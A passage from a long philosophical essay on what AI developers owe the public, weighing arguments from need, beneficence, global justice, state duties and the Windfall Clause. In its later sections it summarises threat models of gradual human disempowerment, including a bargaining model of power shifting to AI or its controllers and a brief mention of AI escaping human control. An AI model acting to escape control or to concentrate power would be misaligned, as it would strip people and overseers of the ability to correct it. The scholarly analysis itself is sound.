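Even so, a claim from need ends once the need is met. One person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, so many people have such a claim now. But once the farmer has enough food, a decent clinic and a good school for her daughter, human rights give her no further claim, even if the developer's profits later grow a hundredfold. A professor in Gothenburg whose needs are already met has no such claim. Human rights therefore support a guaranteed minimum for everyone, which may rise over time, but not a share of the profits.

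### Forceps and seat belts

Arguments from beneficence, the duty to do good for others, have no such cap. The most demanding form requires everyone to always act in the way that brings about the best overall result. A developer would then have to spread the benefits of AI as widely as it could, and everyone else with anything to spare would have to share it too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this is too contested to rely on, so they use a weaker principle, that we ought to do something extraordinarily good when we can do it at "little or minor cost" to ourselves.

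The Chamberlens, who hid their forceps, look like a clear case of breaking this principle. *Childbirth's hidden revolution* (Banoub, Hill and Bonello, 2025) describes how the family arrived in a decorated carriage with a large carved box, sent the relatives out of the room and blindfolded the mother. Their assistants sang and rang bells to cover the sound of the instrument.

But disclosure would have taken away the family's main advantage over other practitioners, so the Chamberlens tried several times to sell the secret instead. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen offered it to the French government. A leading Paris obstetrician tested him on a woman with a severely deformed pelvis, and both she and the baby died. He later found a buyer in Holland but, according to Banoub and colleagues, handed over only one of the forceps' two blades. The historian Adrian Wilson writes that he sold the forceps and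 a related instrument to a party of surgeons around 1694, and that they and their successors kept selling the secret until about 1750. On either account, the technology went to paying customers, and most women in labour still went without it.

Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* reproduces a letter describing a petition to the House of Commons that was also in the family's old house in Essex. In the petition, a Chamberlen lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted that he would disclose a safer method if Parliament paid him. If the offer was sincere, Parliament could have covered most of what it would cost him to do the right thing and disclose the method.

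Sharing its seat belt design cost Volvo much less, because it went on selling cars. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* states that the company immediately made the patent available to all car makers. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* suggests that it did so only around 1963, when all Volvos already had front belts. If that is right, Volvo kept a short head start and then shared the design, a compromise that an AI developer could copy.

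An open patent was not enough to protect drivers. Volvo's own customers resisted the belt at first. The CDC's *Seat Belt Use* reports that in surveys from 1981 to 1983, more than 20 years after the belt's invention, 76% of American adults said they did not always wear one. In New York, use rose from 16% before the state made belts compulsory to 57% three months afterwards, then fell to 46% after nine months. Deaths among vehicle occupants fell by 17% over those nine months. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* credits the invention with saving at least a million lives worldwide, and governments deserve part of that credit. Similarly, if a developer publishes a diagnostic model, it will not help the farmer's son until somebody trains a health worker to use it.

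The comparison with Volvo fits AI safety research better than it fits AI models. Volvo shared a safety device with its rivals but did not share its engines. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a method for detecting when a model is deceiving the people who oversee it. A developer would lose little by sharing such a method, and rival models would become safer, which would protect the farmer even if she never used one. The developer would lose far more by sharing the model itself, and doing so might also help someone make a pathogen. So under this principle, developers have a stronger duty to publish their safety research than to give away their models.

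Beneficence is usually an imperfect duty, though, so a developer that helped other poor people instead of the farmer would not have wronged her. But a Chamberlen who had the forceps with him at a woman's bedside and refused to use them would have wronged her, because she needed help that only he could give.

### What counts as a minor cost

Frontier developers spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, which is not a minor cost. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged relative to the good it does. By that standard, almost any cost of spreading AI's benefits would be minor, since those benefits might be enormous.

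This makes the principle too strong. It would require a healthy person to die so that their organs could save strangers, because one life is a small cost relative to the benefit if enough strangers are saved. The weaker principle was attractive because it did not require such sacrifices. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the philosopher Richard Miller and others also count the absolute cost to the giver. They answer that morality sometimes imposes substantial costs, which is true, but then the duty no longer rests on the modest principle that most people accept.

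The cost of giving is better measured by how much the giver would have to sacrifice of what it needs or has good reason to want. Counting only the absolute cost would also be odd, because a billion dollars would ruin almost anyone but is less than a tenth of 1% of the value of a company worth $1.4 trillion.

The cost of helping the farmer is only the extra expense of serving her, plus any revenue lost by doing so. The hundreds of billions pay for building and running models for customers, and the company would spend most of that money whether or not it helped her. Suppose an answer costs a tenth of a cent to produce, and a billion people who are too poor to subscribe ask ten questions each a day. Serving them all would lose the company no sales and would cost $3.65 billion a year, or about 1.2% of a $300 billion annual budget.

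These figures are invented, and they leave out a lot. Building a phone network for people who have none would cost far more than providing the answers. Some paying customers would find a way to use the free service. A company that is losing money has less to spare than its spending suggests, and if it had to give away everything it could spare, investors might not pay for the next model. So for now, the "minor cost" principle supports free or very cheap access for people who could not otherwise buy it. It supports larger contributions only as companies come to have more than they need to keep operating.

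### A basic income at 5% of world output

Generosity would take a smaller share of the world's income if AI made the world much richer. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year, along with excellent health care. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the income alone would come to $304 trillion a year, nearly four times the $81 trillion the world produced in 2017.

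| World output compared with 2017 | Total output | Share needed to pay everyone $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | $81 trillion | 375% |
| 10 times | $810 trillion | 38% |
| 75 times | $6,075 trillion | 5% |
| 1,000 times | $81,000 trillion | 0.4% |

If output is measured by what money buys in each country, world output in 2017 was $128 trillion, and growth of about 50 times is enough. Bostrom and colleagues therefore give a range of 50 to 75 times, or roughly six doublings. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about 210 years. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy might double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence.

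They use this example to show how growth changes what generosity costs. A basic income today would be small, yet it would take a large share of national output and might lead many people to stop working. In the imagined economy, it would be generous, cost little and hardly affect production, because machines would do most of the work. Even someone who cared only slightly about strangers should then support it. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about a very rich state that could end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its output. It would matter enormously that the state gave something, but it might not matter much whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

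The 5% is a share of world output, however, and AI developers would receive only part of that output. If their revenue were 10% of world output, paying for everyone's income would take half of it. The cost would be minor for the world but not for them, so someone would also have to collect money from everyone else who had become rich. The arithmetic therefore supports a tax more than a duty on developers alone, and it applies only once the growth has arrived.

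### Luck in where people are born

Some philosophers, usually called luck egalitarians, object to poverty because it is unfair as well as because it is bad for the poor. They start from the premise that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Nobody chooses where to be born, yet a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country, according to figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. They add that it is almost impossible to earn a rich country's average income in a country where output per person is under $1,000 a year. So fortunate people have a duty to make life chances more equal, and access to powerful technology is one of the best ways to do it.

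Unlike a claim from need, a claim from fairness continues after a farmer has enough to eat, for as long as other people's children have better chances than hers. It also applies well to infants, who have had no opportunity to contribute or make mistakes.

But equality doesn't give everyone a claim. The professor's daughter in Gothenburg is among the luckiest children in the world, so equality gives her no reason to expect more. It could even count in favour of withholding AI from everybody, which would help no one, because a technology that nobody has cannot make life chances less equal. Many philosophers therefore prefer the view that benefits matter more the worse off a person is. This would give the farmer one of the strongest claims without treating her neighbours' good fortune as a problem.

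A libertarian like Nozick would object that bad luck is not a wrong. If it rains in one district and not in the next, the people in the wet district have not done anything to the people in the dry one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that someone may agree that the world is unfair and still doubt that unfairness alone creates a duty. They answer that fairness matters in ordinary moral life and that we have weighty reasons to prefer fairer outcomes. That is plausible, but a reason to prefer an outcome is weaker than a duty owed to the person who would benefit from it.

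The argument also has little to do with AI companies in particular. A dentist in Norway was as lucky in her birthplace as an engineer at OpenAI. If both owe something to people born in poor countries, the engineer's employer owes more only because it is richer or can do something the dentist cannot.

### Unfair rules in the world economy

The farmer has a stronger complaint if other people's policies, and not only bad luck, helped to make her poor. Suppose a rich country subsidizes its maize growers, who sell their surplus in her local market for less than it costs her to grow maize. Trade rules permit this, and her government had little say in writing them.

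Gabriel and Kasirzadeh generalize the complaint. Philosophers usually apply principles of distributive justice to a society because its members cooperate, its rules are backed by force, and those rules shape people's lives in ways they cannot avoid. All three conditions hold, at least to some extent, for the world economy. Its rules also seem to fall short of almost any standard of justice. Whoever seizes power in a country can sell its minerals abroad as if he owned them. Companies can often escape liability for harm they do in other countries. Some 650 million people go hungry. So everyone who takes part in the world economy shares a responsibility to make it fairer, and those with more power, such as AI developers, have a larger share.

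Not everyone accepts that justice applies across borders in this way. Rawls wrote his principles for the main institutions of a single society. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks citizens of the same state owe one another much more than they owe outsiders, though he accepts that we owe "some minimal concern" to anyone facing starvation. Economists also disagree about how much poverty results from unfair rules and how much from bad government at home. Trade has helped many poor countries grow.

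If the rules are unjust, the obvious remedy is to change them, perhaps by ending the maize subsidy, and a share of AI profits would be a substitute. Most developers had no part in writing farm policy, so the farmer has a stronger complaint against the governments that did. Her complaint against a developer becomes much stronger if the developer has used an unfair rule itself, for instance by buying metals from a dictator who kept the money. The developer then owes something for its own conduct and cannot treat the payment as charity.

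### Why the duty might fall on states

A developer could accept that the farmer has a claim and still tell her to take it to a government. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has given a well-known reason for this. Everyone has a duty to respect a person's right not to be assaulted, but a right to food or medicine doesn't settle who must provide it. Until some institution decides who must supply whom, nobody in particular has failed a hungry person, and it is hard to say that she has a claim in Hohfeld's strict sense.

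States can make that decision and raise the money. A tax applies the same rule to all companies, so it doesn't put generous developers at a competitive disadvantage, and voters can remove a government that spends the proceeds badly. Institutional theories of justice, such as Rawls's, therefore give public institutions the main responsibility for fair distribution and leave companies free to pursue their own aims within the rules.

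Human rights law divides responsibility in much the same way. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights places duties on states, and the UN committee that monitors it wants states to require companies, especially big technology companies, to check for and prevent human rights violations. A state should also regulate the multinational companies it controls when they operate abroad. For most frontier developers, that state is the United States, which has not ratified the Covenant, as Bostrom and colleagues note.

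In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman objected that an executive who spends a company's money on social causes is in effect taxing its shareholders and deciding how to use the revenue, although nobody elected him to do either. Friedman argued that executives should make as much money as they can within the law and ordinary ethical custom, and that shareholders who want to give to charity can do it themselves.

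Friedman was right that corporate giving puts public decisions in private hands. If a developer chose which countries got good diagnostic tools, the farmer would have no vote on the choice. But his objection assumes that shareholders are entitled to keep the money. An executive who pays the company's suppliers is not taxing its owners, because the company owes the suppliers. If the company also owes the farmer something, paying her is not a tax on the owners either. Shareholders' rights cannot settle whether it owes her anything, because what shareholders are entitled to keep depends on the answer. The objection is even weaker for OpenAI, whose investors bought shares in a company with a stated public purpose.

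The case for leaving things to states applies mainly to sharing benefits, and it does not excuse a company that endangers people. The duty not to put the farmer at serious risk is a duty to refrain, so no institution has to assign it. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies must respect human rights even where states fail to protect them.

### When states do not act

Telling the farmer to go to her government is reasonable only if that government can help. Her government cannot tax a company in San Francisco on profits made elsewhere, and it may be too poor or too corrupt to run a clinic. The American government could tax the company but does not think it owes her anything. The philosopher Cristina Lafont describes this as a mismatch, since everyone has human rights but the duties fall primarily on states. O'Neill herself complains in *Global justice* (2012) that many theories assume,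 without enough argument, that states must come first. In *Agents of Justice*, she observes that this assumption runs into difficulty when states are unjust or weak.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that duties can pass to others. They borrow the phrase "waves of duty" from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. If the farmer's own state fails her, the duty spreads to richer states, and if they fail too, it reaches whoever is most able to help. A developer with a useful model may then have to "pick up the slack".

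Suppose ten children are drowning in a lake and ten adults are on the shore, each of whom could easily save two. Five adults walk away. The philosopher Liam Murphy holds that each remaining adult has done a fair share after saving one child, because one person's wrongdoing should not increase what another owes. But five children would still be in the water, and most of us would think badly of someone who stopped at one. The duty to save them does seem to pass to the remaining adults when a second rescue is easy.

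But poverty, unlike drowning, continues from year to year, so other people can change their behaviour in response to the rescuer's help. If a developer pays for the farmer's clinic every year, her government may spend its health budget on soldiers. The developer would then owe more because the government had behaved worse. A company should therefore help under terms that the government has agreed to, with a plan for handing the work back. Such terms would also protect the farmer from depending on a foreign company that could switch off her clinic's diagnostic model when it changed its prices.

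The argument from ability also singles out developers for only some tasks. Only a few companies can provide a frontier model, so if her son needs one, the duty falls on them. Many companies and most rich states can provide money, and an AI developer is no better at digging wells than an oil company of the same size. The argument therefore gives her a stronger claim to use the technology than to receive a developer's money.

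When several developers could help the farmer, each can say that one of the others should. Five lifeguards could say the same about one swimmer, but if she drowned while each waited for the rest, we would blame all five, because they owed it to her to settle who would go. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed on common commitments about auditing, so they could also agree on which of them will serve which countries. This answers part of O'Neill's objection, because the farmer can demand that the companies take part in assigning the duty to help her even before anyone has assigned it.

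States and companies can also split the work. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights suggests that governments offer "market entry rewards", which pay for successful research without relying on sales. A group of rich states could pay a developer to build a maize model that works in the farmer's language and on a cheap phone. The developer would provide what only it can, and taxpayers would cover the cost, much as the Chamberlens' petition proposed.

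A developer that prefers to leave the matter to governments has to let them act. It cannot consistently say that states should help the farmer while it lobbies against the taxes that would pay for her clinic or moves its profits to countries that barely tax them. If it does, it is partly responsible for states failing her, and it owes her something for that even if duties never pass from states to companies.

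## Whether claims survive the loss of economic value

A poor farmer can still sell her maize, and her son may one day find a job in the city. If AI and robots come to do most paid work, nobody may need her crop or her son's labour. An American warehouse worker who lost his job to a machine would have the same problem, though he would start out richer. On some theories of justice, people who can offer nothing in return have no claims. Those theories would end developers' obligations to the public at about the time the developers became rich enough to meet them.

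Philosophers test such theories by considering babies, who contribute nothing to the economy, and people with severe disabilities, some of whom never will. Most of us believe that we owe them food, care and protection anyway, and that neglecting them would be unjust as well as unkind.

### Justice as a bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive justice from self-interest. Everyone does better where people keep agreements and leave one another's property alone. A rational person will therefore accept limits on her conduct if others accept them too and she gains from the arrangement. For Gauthier, those limits are what justice requires. Philosophers call this view justice as mutual advantage, and it appeals because it gives even a selfish executive a reason to be just.

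But nobody gains from a bargain with someone who has nothing to offer. Gauthier accepted that people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on such bargains, as do animals and the unborn. David Hume reached a similar conclusion in 1751 by imagining rational creatures who live among us but are too weak ever to resist us. He thought we should treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. If machines did all the work and policing, the people who controlled them could see everyone else the same way.

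Defenders of mutual advantage can reply that babies grow up and contribute. That is true of most babies now, but not of a child who will never be able to work, and it would be true of hardly anyone born into an economy without human jobs. Defenders can also say that parents care about their children and would insist on protection for them in any bargain. But this would protect a disabled child only while someone with bargaining power loved her. It would not protect an orphan or a child whose parents had lost their own economic value.

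Gauthier's theory does give the farmer some protection. His bargain starts from a version of Locke's proviso, so developers could not enrich themselves by making her worse off. He also argued that it is rational to be the kind of person who keeps fair agreements even when breaking one would be advantageous, because others will deal only with such people. So people who still have something to offer could trade their labour and cooperation now for a share of what machines produce later. On Gauthier's view, the developers should honour that deal even after those people have become useless to them. This would help the farmer only if somebody made the deal in time and included her.

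### Doing one's share

John Rawls also described society as a cooperative scheme, but he did not think strength entitled anyone to better terms. In 1963 he wrote that we owe justice to those who are capable of a sense of justice. On this view, the warehouse worker is still owed justice after he loses his job because he keeps that capacity, but the reasoning may not cover a person with a profound cognitive disability, who may never have it.

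Rawls worked out his principles for "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life" and left severe disability for later. If AI does most paid work, nearly everybody would be among the cases he postponed, at least in terms of economic cooperation. He also wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim to public funds. Unlike the surfer, who could work and chooses not to, a warehouse worker replaced by AI would take a job if there were one.

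The political theorist Stuart White builds on that difference in *The Civic Minimum* (2003). He argues that when a society's institutions are fair enough, people who take a decent share of what it produces owe a contribution in return, in proportion to their ability. Caring for a child or a sick parent can count as a contribution. Someone who cannot contribute owes nothing and keeps her share, so White's theory handles disability much better than Gauthier's. It also protects the warehouse worker, who is not taking advantage of anyone.

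An exemption explains why a person who cannot work keeps her share, but not why she had one in the first place. That must depend on something else about her, such as being an equal member of the community. Membership supports the warehouse worker's claim more than the farmer's, because the farmer is not a citizen of the country where the profits arise.

The objection to paying the surfer also weakens as work disappears. He seems to exploit other people because they work to produce what he consumes. If machines produce it, nobody else has to work on his behalf.

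### Justice owed to persons

The philosopher Allen Buchanan distinguished these views in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). Under what he called justice as reciprocity, only people who can contribute to the joint product have a right to a share of society's resources. Under subject-centred justice, rights depend on a person's own features, such as her needs, whether or not she is useful to others.

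Buchanan also pointed out that a person's ability to contribute depends partly on how her society organizes its work. A man who cannot read may be an excellent herdsman but nearly unemployable in an insurance office. AI developers are helping to design an economy in which many people have no role, so they can hardly cite a person's inability to contribute as a reason to owe him nothing if they helped cause it.

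Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) argues from human dignity that every person is entitled to a threshold level of certain capabilities, including health, play and friendship. One of its examples is Sesha Kittay, a philosopher's daughter who cannot walk, talk or read, but who loves music and returns affection. On this view, a society that neglected Sesha would treat her unjustly, even though it could never recover the cost of her care.

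Nussbaum's account explains what most people already believe about babies and disabled people without relying on their parents' influence or their future earnings. If we accept it for Sesha, we cannot deny it to the warehouse worker just because he is no longer productive. But Nussbaum's threshold is a minimum, so it would entitle him to a decent life and not to a fixed share of a developer's profits. It also leaves open whether the developer or his government must provide for him.

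A follower of Gauthier could object that the powerful have no selfish reason to respect rights of this kind. That may be true, but a child whose parents mistreat her has a claim against them even if they will never suffer for it. Enforcing a claim is a separate matter, and it would become much harder for most of the public if they lost their economic value.

### Losing the power to press a claim

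*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. People with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their incomes.

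Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower argument about incentives in their essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025). They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a leader's hold on power. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would earn little by educating its citizens. At best, they write, most people would then have to rely on charity. That would resemble Feinberg's Nowheresville, where people may be treated kindly but can't demand it.

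Their main evidence is the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse government than their wealth would suggest. But the cases they cite differ widely. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s.

| | Early deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Early deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
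|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

The figures are for child mortality in Oman and infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but the difference in progress is clear. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI tokens, nevertheless lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. A ruler who does not need his people's taxes may still build clinics. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists from whom Drago and Laine take this comparison, think such rulers do so when they fear a revolt.

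Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, but the country was a stable democracy with honest officials before anyone found the oil. Drago and Laine infer that good institutions have to come first, and they doubt that fear of revolt will protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. *Position* similarly recommends that governments pass redistributive taxes while they still have a reason to care about voters.

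### How much leverage people need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns this worry into a bargaining model. One side is the general population. The other is AI, or, if AI remains a tool, the people who control it. Taking the second reading, suppose that the controllers could produce a fraction θ of their full output without anyone else's help, and that the public could destroy a further fraction γ if talks broke down. Let *x* be the share of all resources that people need in order to live as well as they did before AI. Controllers who care nothing for other people will agree to leave them that much only if

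*x* < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive, so that people need only 10% of them to live as well as before, and suppose people cannot threaten anyone. They can keep that standard of living as long as AI's controllers depend on them for more than 10% of output. If that dependence falls to 5%, the controllers will offer at most 5% of resources, half of what people need.

Many people would lose their leverage before their work lost its economic value. When a company can choose among thousands of similar workers, the workers undercut one another, and each gets no more than they would have if talks had failed. This puts warehouse workers in a weak position even while warehouses need staff. A small group that controls an essential supply of chips could do very well for as long as those chips are needed.

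Growth does not solve the problem by itself. It makes people cheaper to support, but as Mohseni points out, an owner who cares nothing for them has no reason to pay even a small cost. People can also end up worse off than before AI, without any violence, if the machines' owners outbid them for land and energy. A bargain on those terms might be the best the farmer could get, but it would still break Gauthier's proviso, which compares her position with how she would have lived if the other side had not been there.

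Mohseni thinks commitments are most likely to work if people secure them while still able to halt the move to independent AI. Later promises would reflect the other side's greater strength, and by then the other side might be able to outwit whoever enforced them.

### Whether everyone would lose power

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers the best criticism of the broader forecast that AI will disempower all of humanity. Davidson accepts that wages may vanish and that states may lose their reason to serve citizens. But he argues that human owners would still receive income from capital, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. He sees no good reason why the heads of a few states and companies would let themselves lose power if their AI did what they wanted. So he expects power to become concentrated among a few people, unless AI escapes human control.

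That outcome seems more likely, but it would not comfort most people. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares. The farmer owns none. Investment income is also a fragile substitute for a wage. A pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry because she can't fall back on work, as someone younger who loses her savings probably could.

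Whether Davidson is right matters a great deal for moral claims. If a few people still control the wealth, the farmer can name someone who is able to help her and who wrongs her by refusing. If nobody is in control, she needs help just as much, but there may be no one left who can give it.

Other critics think that people will push back. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of the Central Claim, assume uninterrupted technological progress. The law paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Drago and Laine concede in *The Intelligence Curse* that incentives do not determine everything, because cultures and institutions change slowly. American voters can still change AI policy, but the farmer depends on them to use that power for people like her.

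### Workers' share of income

American workers' share of the economy's income is already shrinking. Their pay and benefits fell from about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). This year is on course to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

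The Bureau of Labor Statistics separately measures workers' compensation as a share of the value of output. This share was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Fortune, 2026), and 1.6% lower than a year earlier (FRED, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026, it had fallen to 52.9% (Daily Sabah, *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low*, 2026).

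These numbers fit Drago and Laine's account but are weak evidence for it. A fall from 58% to 49.6% over 56 years is about 0.15 percentage points a year, and at that pace the workers' share would take more than three centuries to reach zero. Much of the fall came before chatbots were on sale. Daily Sabah attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to factories moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. A smaller share also does not have to mean lower pay. Real weekly earnings hardly changed in the first half of 2026.

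The figures are better evidence that workers can lose leverage long before they stop being useful. Elise Gould, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, said the main reason for the fall was that workers "just don't have leverage to bid up their wages". They still do most of the country's work and receive half of its income.

### Whether past work still counts

If a developer owes a novelist for training on her books, it still owes her after its models write better novels than she does, just as a retired bus driver is still owed his pension. The value of her claim by then depends on whether the company owes her a fixed debt or a stake. The earlier illustration gave the author of a 100,000-word book about $4,200. A debt without interest would stay at that amount, while a stake that kept pace with an economy that doubled six times would grow to about $269,000.

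Claims like this can pass to people born later. If a man dies before his employer pays him, his heirs can collect the wages. American copyright usually lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so a novelist's grandchildren may still be selling licences to her work.

But while the novelist could base her claim on her own work, her grandson, who inherits it, can base it only on having been born into the right family. A child whose grandparents stacked shelves would get nothing. A system that paid people only for their ancestors' contributions would, within a generation or two, produce the inequality of birth that luck egalitarians condemn.

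For young children, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely instead on the developers' debt to science, which developers could repay by funding the next generation's education. This debt is a good reason to teach the farmer's daughter mathematics if she might make a discovery, but a much weaker one if AI makes the discoveries. The case for her schooling would then have to rest on what education does for her own life.

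A claim to a shared inheritance is better suited to people born later, since heirs do not have to be useful. But a right to *use* humanity's knowledge is worth less to someone who cannot earn anything with it. Paine's ground rent, applied to the land and energy that machines use, is a stronger claim, because he meant each new generation to receive it on coming of age.

### Four people in 2040

Suppose that by 2040 machines do most paid work. A novelist lives comfortably on her savings, and no developer has ever paid her for training on her books. A warehouse worker in Ohio lost his job ten years ago and has little saved. The farmer has still left no trace online. A girl born in 2035 lives in the warehouse worker's town, and her parents have neither jobs nor shares.

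| Ground | Novelist | Warehouse worker | Farmer | Child born in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promises to the public | If they include her | If they include him | If they include her | If they are still in force |
| Supplying data | Yes, for her books | Only if recordings of his work trained the machines | No | Only by inheritance |
| Work and taxes that supported AI | Small | Small | Slight, if any | None |
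| Shared knowledge and resources | Equal with the others | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Need and human rights | None for now | Once savings and benefits run out | Strong | Strong if her parents cannot provide |
| Bad luck of birth | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Unjust rules in the world economy | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

Of the four, the novelist has the clearest claim as a contributor and needs the money least. If developers paid only for data, she would be the only one sure to be paid.

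No ground gives the warehouse worker a claim just because he lost his job to a machine. Nozick said that his version of the proviso does not cover people who lose out to a competitor. The worker has a better case against his fellow citizens. He did his share for decades under rules that tied a decent income to work, and on White's view he should not lose that income because the work has gone. *How to Count AIs* suggests that redistribution could focus on people who lose their jobs to automation. That would help him but not the girl, who has never had a job.

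A person who has contributed nothing, and may never have the chance to, has as strong a claim as anyone not to be put at risk, but the usual ways of pricing that claim would undervalue it. In American lawsuits over a death, much of the compensation often replaces the victim's lost earnings, so by that measure little would be owed for the death of someone who was never going to earn anything. A developer that had to pay for the risks it imposed would then owe less for each life as its own products made people less employable. Any payment for risk would have to use a value of life that does not depend on wages.

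The argument from the world economy also changes, because the girl may have nothing to trade and so may not count as a partner in global cooperation. But the argument also rests on the force behind the economy's rules, and that force would remain in 2040. The police would keep her off the developers' land and out of their data centres, and she would grow up under property rules she had no part in making. The people who gain from those rules would owe her a justification for them, and they could not justify the rules by saying that she has nothing to offer.

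## How much is owed, and in what form

Even if the people who gain from AI owe the girl born in 2035 a justification, that doesn't determine what to pay her. Proposals for sharing the benefits range from cheap chatbots to half of the industry's shares, and they differ on whom to pay as well as how much.

### What customers already get

A developer's simplest answer is that it has already given the public what it owes, because inventors usually keep very little of what their inventions are worth. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Rivals copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers got almost all the rest.

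AI's users seem to be benefiting too. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. Users wanted $98 on average. From this, the economists estimated that some 82 million users gained a total of about $97 billion in 2024. GDP figures miss most of this gain because many people use the free versions.

This is a good answer to the claim from shared knowledge. A company that turns common knowledge into something worth $100 and keeps $2 has given most of the value back. But Nordhaus's ratio may not hold for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $2.65 trillion. If that were 2.2% of the value of their innovations, the total would be about $120 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. The comparison is crude, since part of a company's value is an ordinary return on the money investors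 put in. Still, investors must be expecting either an extremely valuable technology or a much larger share for its owners than inventors have usually kept.

The average also doesn't show who gains. Someone who lives on $3 a day earns less than $98 in a month, so she could not have named that price, and without an internet connection she gains nothing directly. If a warehouse worker valued his chatbot at $98 a month but lost a job that paid him thirty times as much, the survey would record only the $98.

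Low prices are a poor way to compensate people for risk, because the people a company endangers may not be its customers. A chemical factory that sells good paint has not thereby compensated its neighbours for the danger it puts them in. Free access works best for meeting claims based on need. A developer that gives the farmer's clinic a working diagnostic tool has met part of her claim of that kind, whatever it charges banks.

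### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any historically unprecedented profit. They wanted companies to sign early, while such a profit was still unlikely and the expected cost of the promise was low. They also think this low expected cost would allow American company directors to agree to the contract lawfully.

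The donation would depend on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output. Under the proposal's illustrative schedule, a company would give nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above 10%.

"The Windfall Clause" applies this schedule to a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is projected to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). It would donate $488.12 billion in total, a little under a tenth of its profit, or about $49 per person if 10 billion people are alive.

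| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Donation | Donation per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $268 billion | 0.1% | $0 | $0 |
| $2.68 trillion | 1% | $24 billion | $2.40 |
| $5 trillion | 1.9% | $488 billion | $49 |
| $26.8 trillion | 10% | $4.8 trillion | $485 |
| $134 trillion | 50% | $58 trillion | $5,800 |

The clause would therefore pay people a decent income only if one company came to dominate the world economy. Even Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, because its profit was about 0.06% of world output.

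The clause suits the claim from shared knowledge, which is strongest against profits that exceed a fair return. It would also benefit people in every country, whereas taxes, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, mostly benefit the citizens of the state that collects them. But companies would donate far less under the schedule if the same profits were split among them, which matters now that several developers are close rivals. One company with a profit of $9.6 trillion would donate about $1.4 trillion. If four companies each earned a quarter of that profit, each would stay just under the 1% line, and together they would donate about $85 billion. Basing the schedule on the whole industry's profits would fix this.

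Profit is also an unreliable measure of what a company owes. A company can spend all its income on data centres for years and report no profit while its rising share price makes its owners extremely rich. The payment required by the clause is also not tied to danger, so a developer could expose everyone to a serious risk, fail commercially and owe nothing.

The farmer could not enforce the contract either, unless it named people like her. Companies would sign it with "distributors", the bodies that hand out the money, so she would be an outsider like those in Hohfeld's salad example.

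Companies might sign the clause to please the public and their own staff. O'Keefe and colleagues, whose funders included OpenAI, add that governments may be less likely to "excessively tax or expropriate" a company that has signed. The public benefits from this only if the company would pay more under the clause than it would save in tax.

### Half the shares

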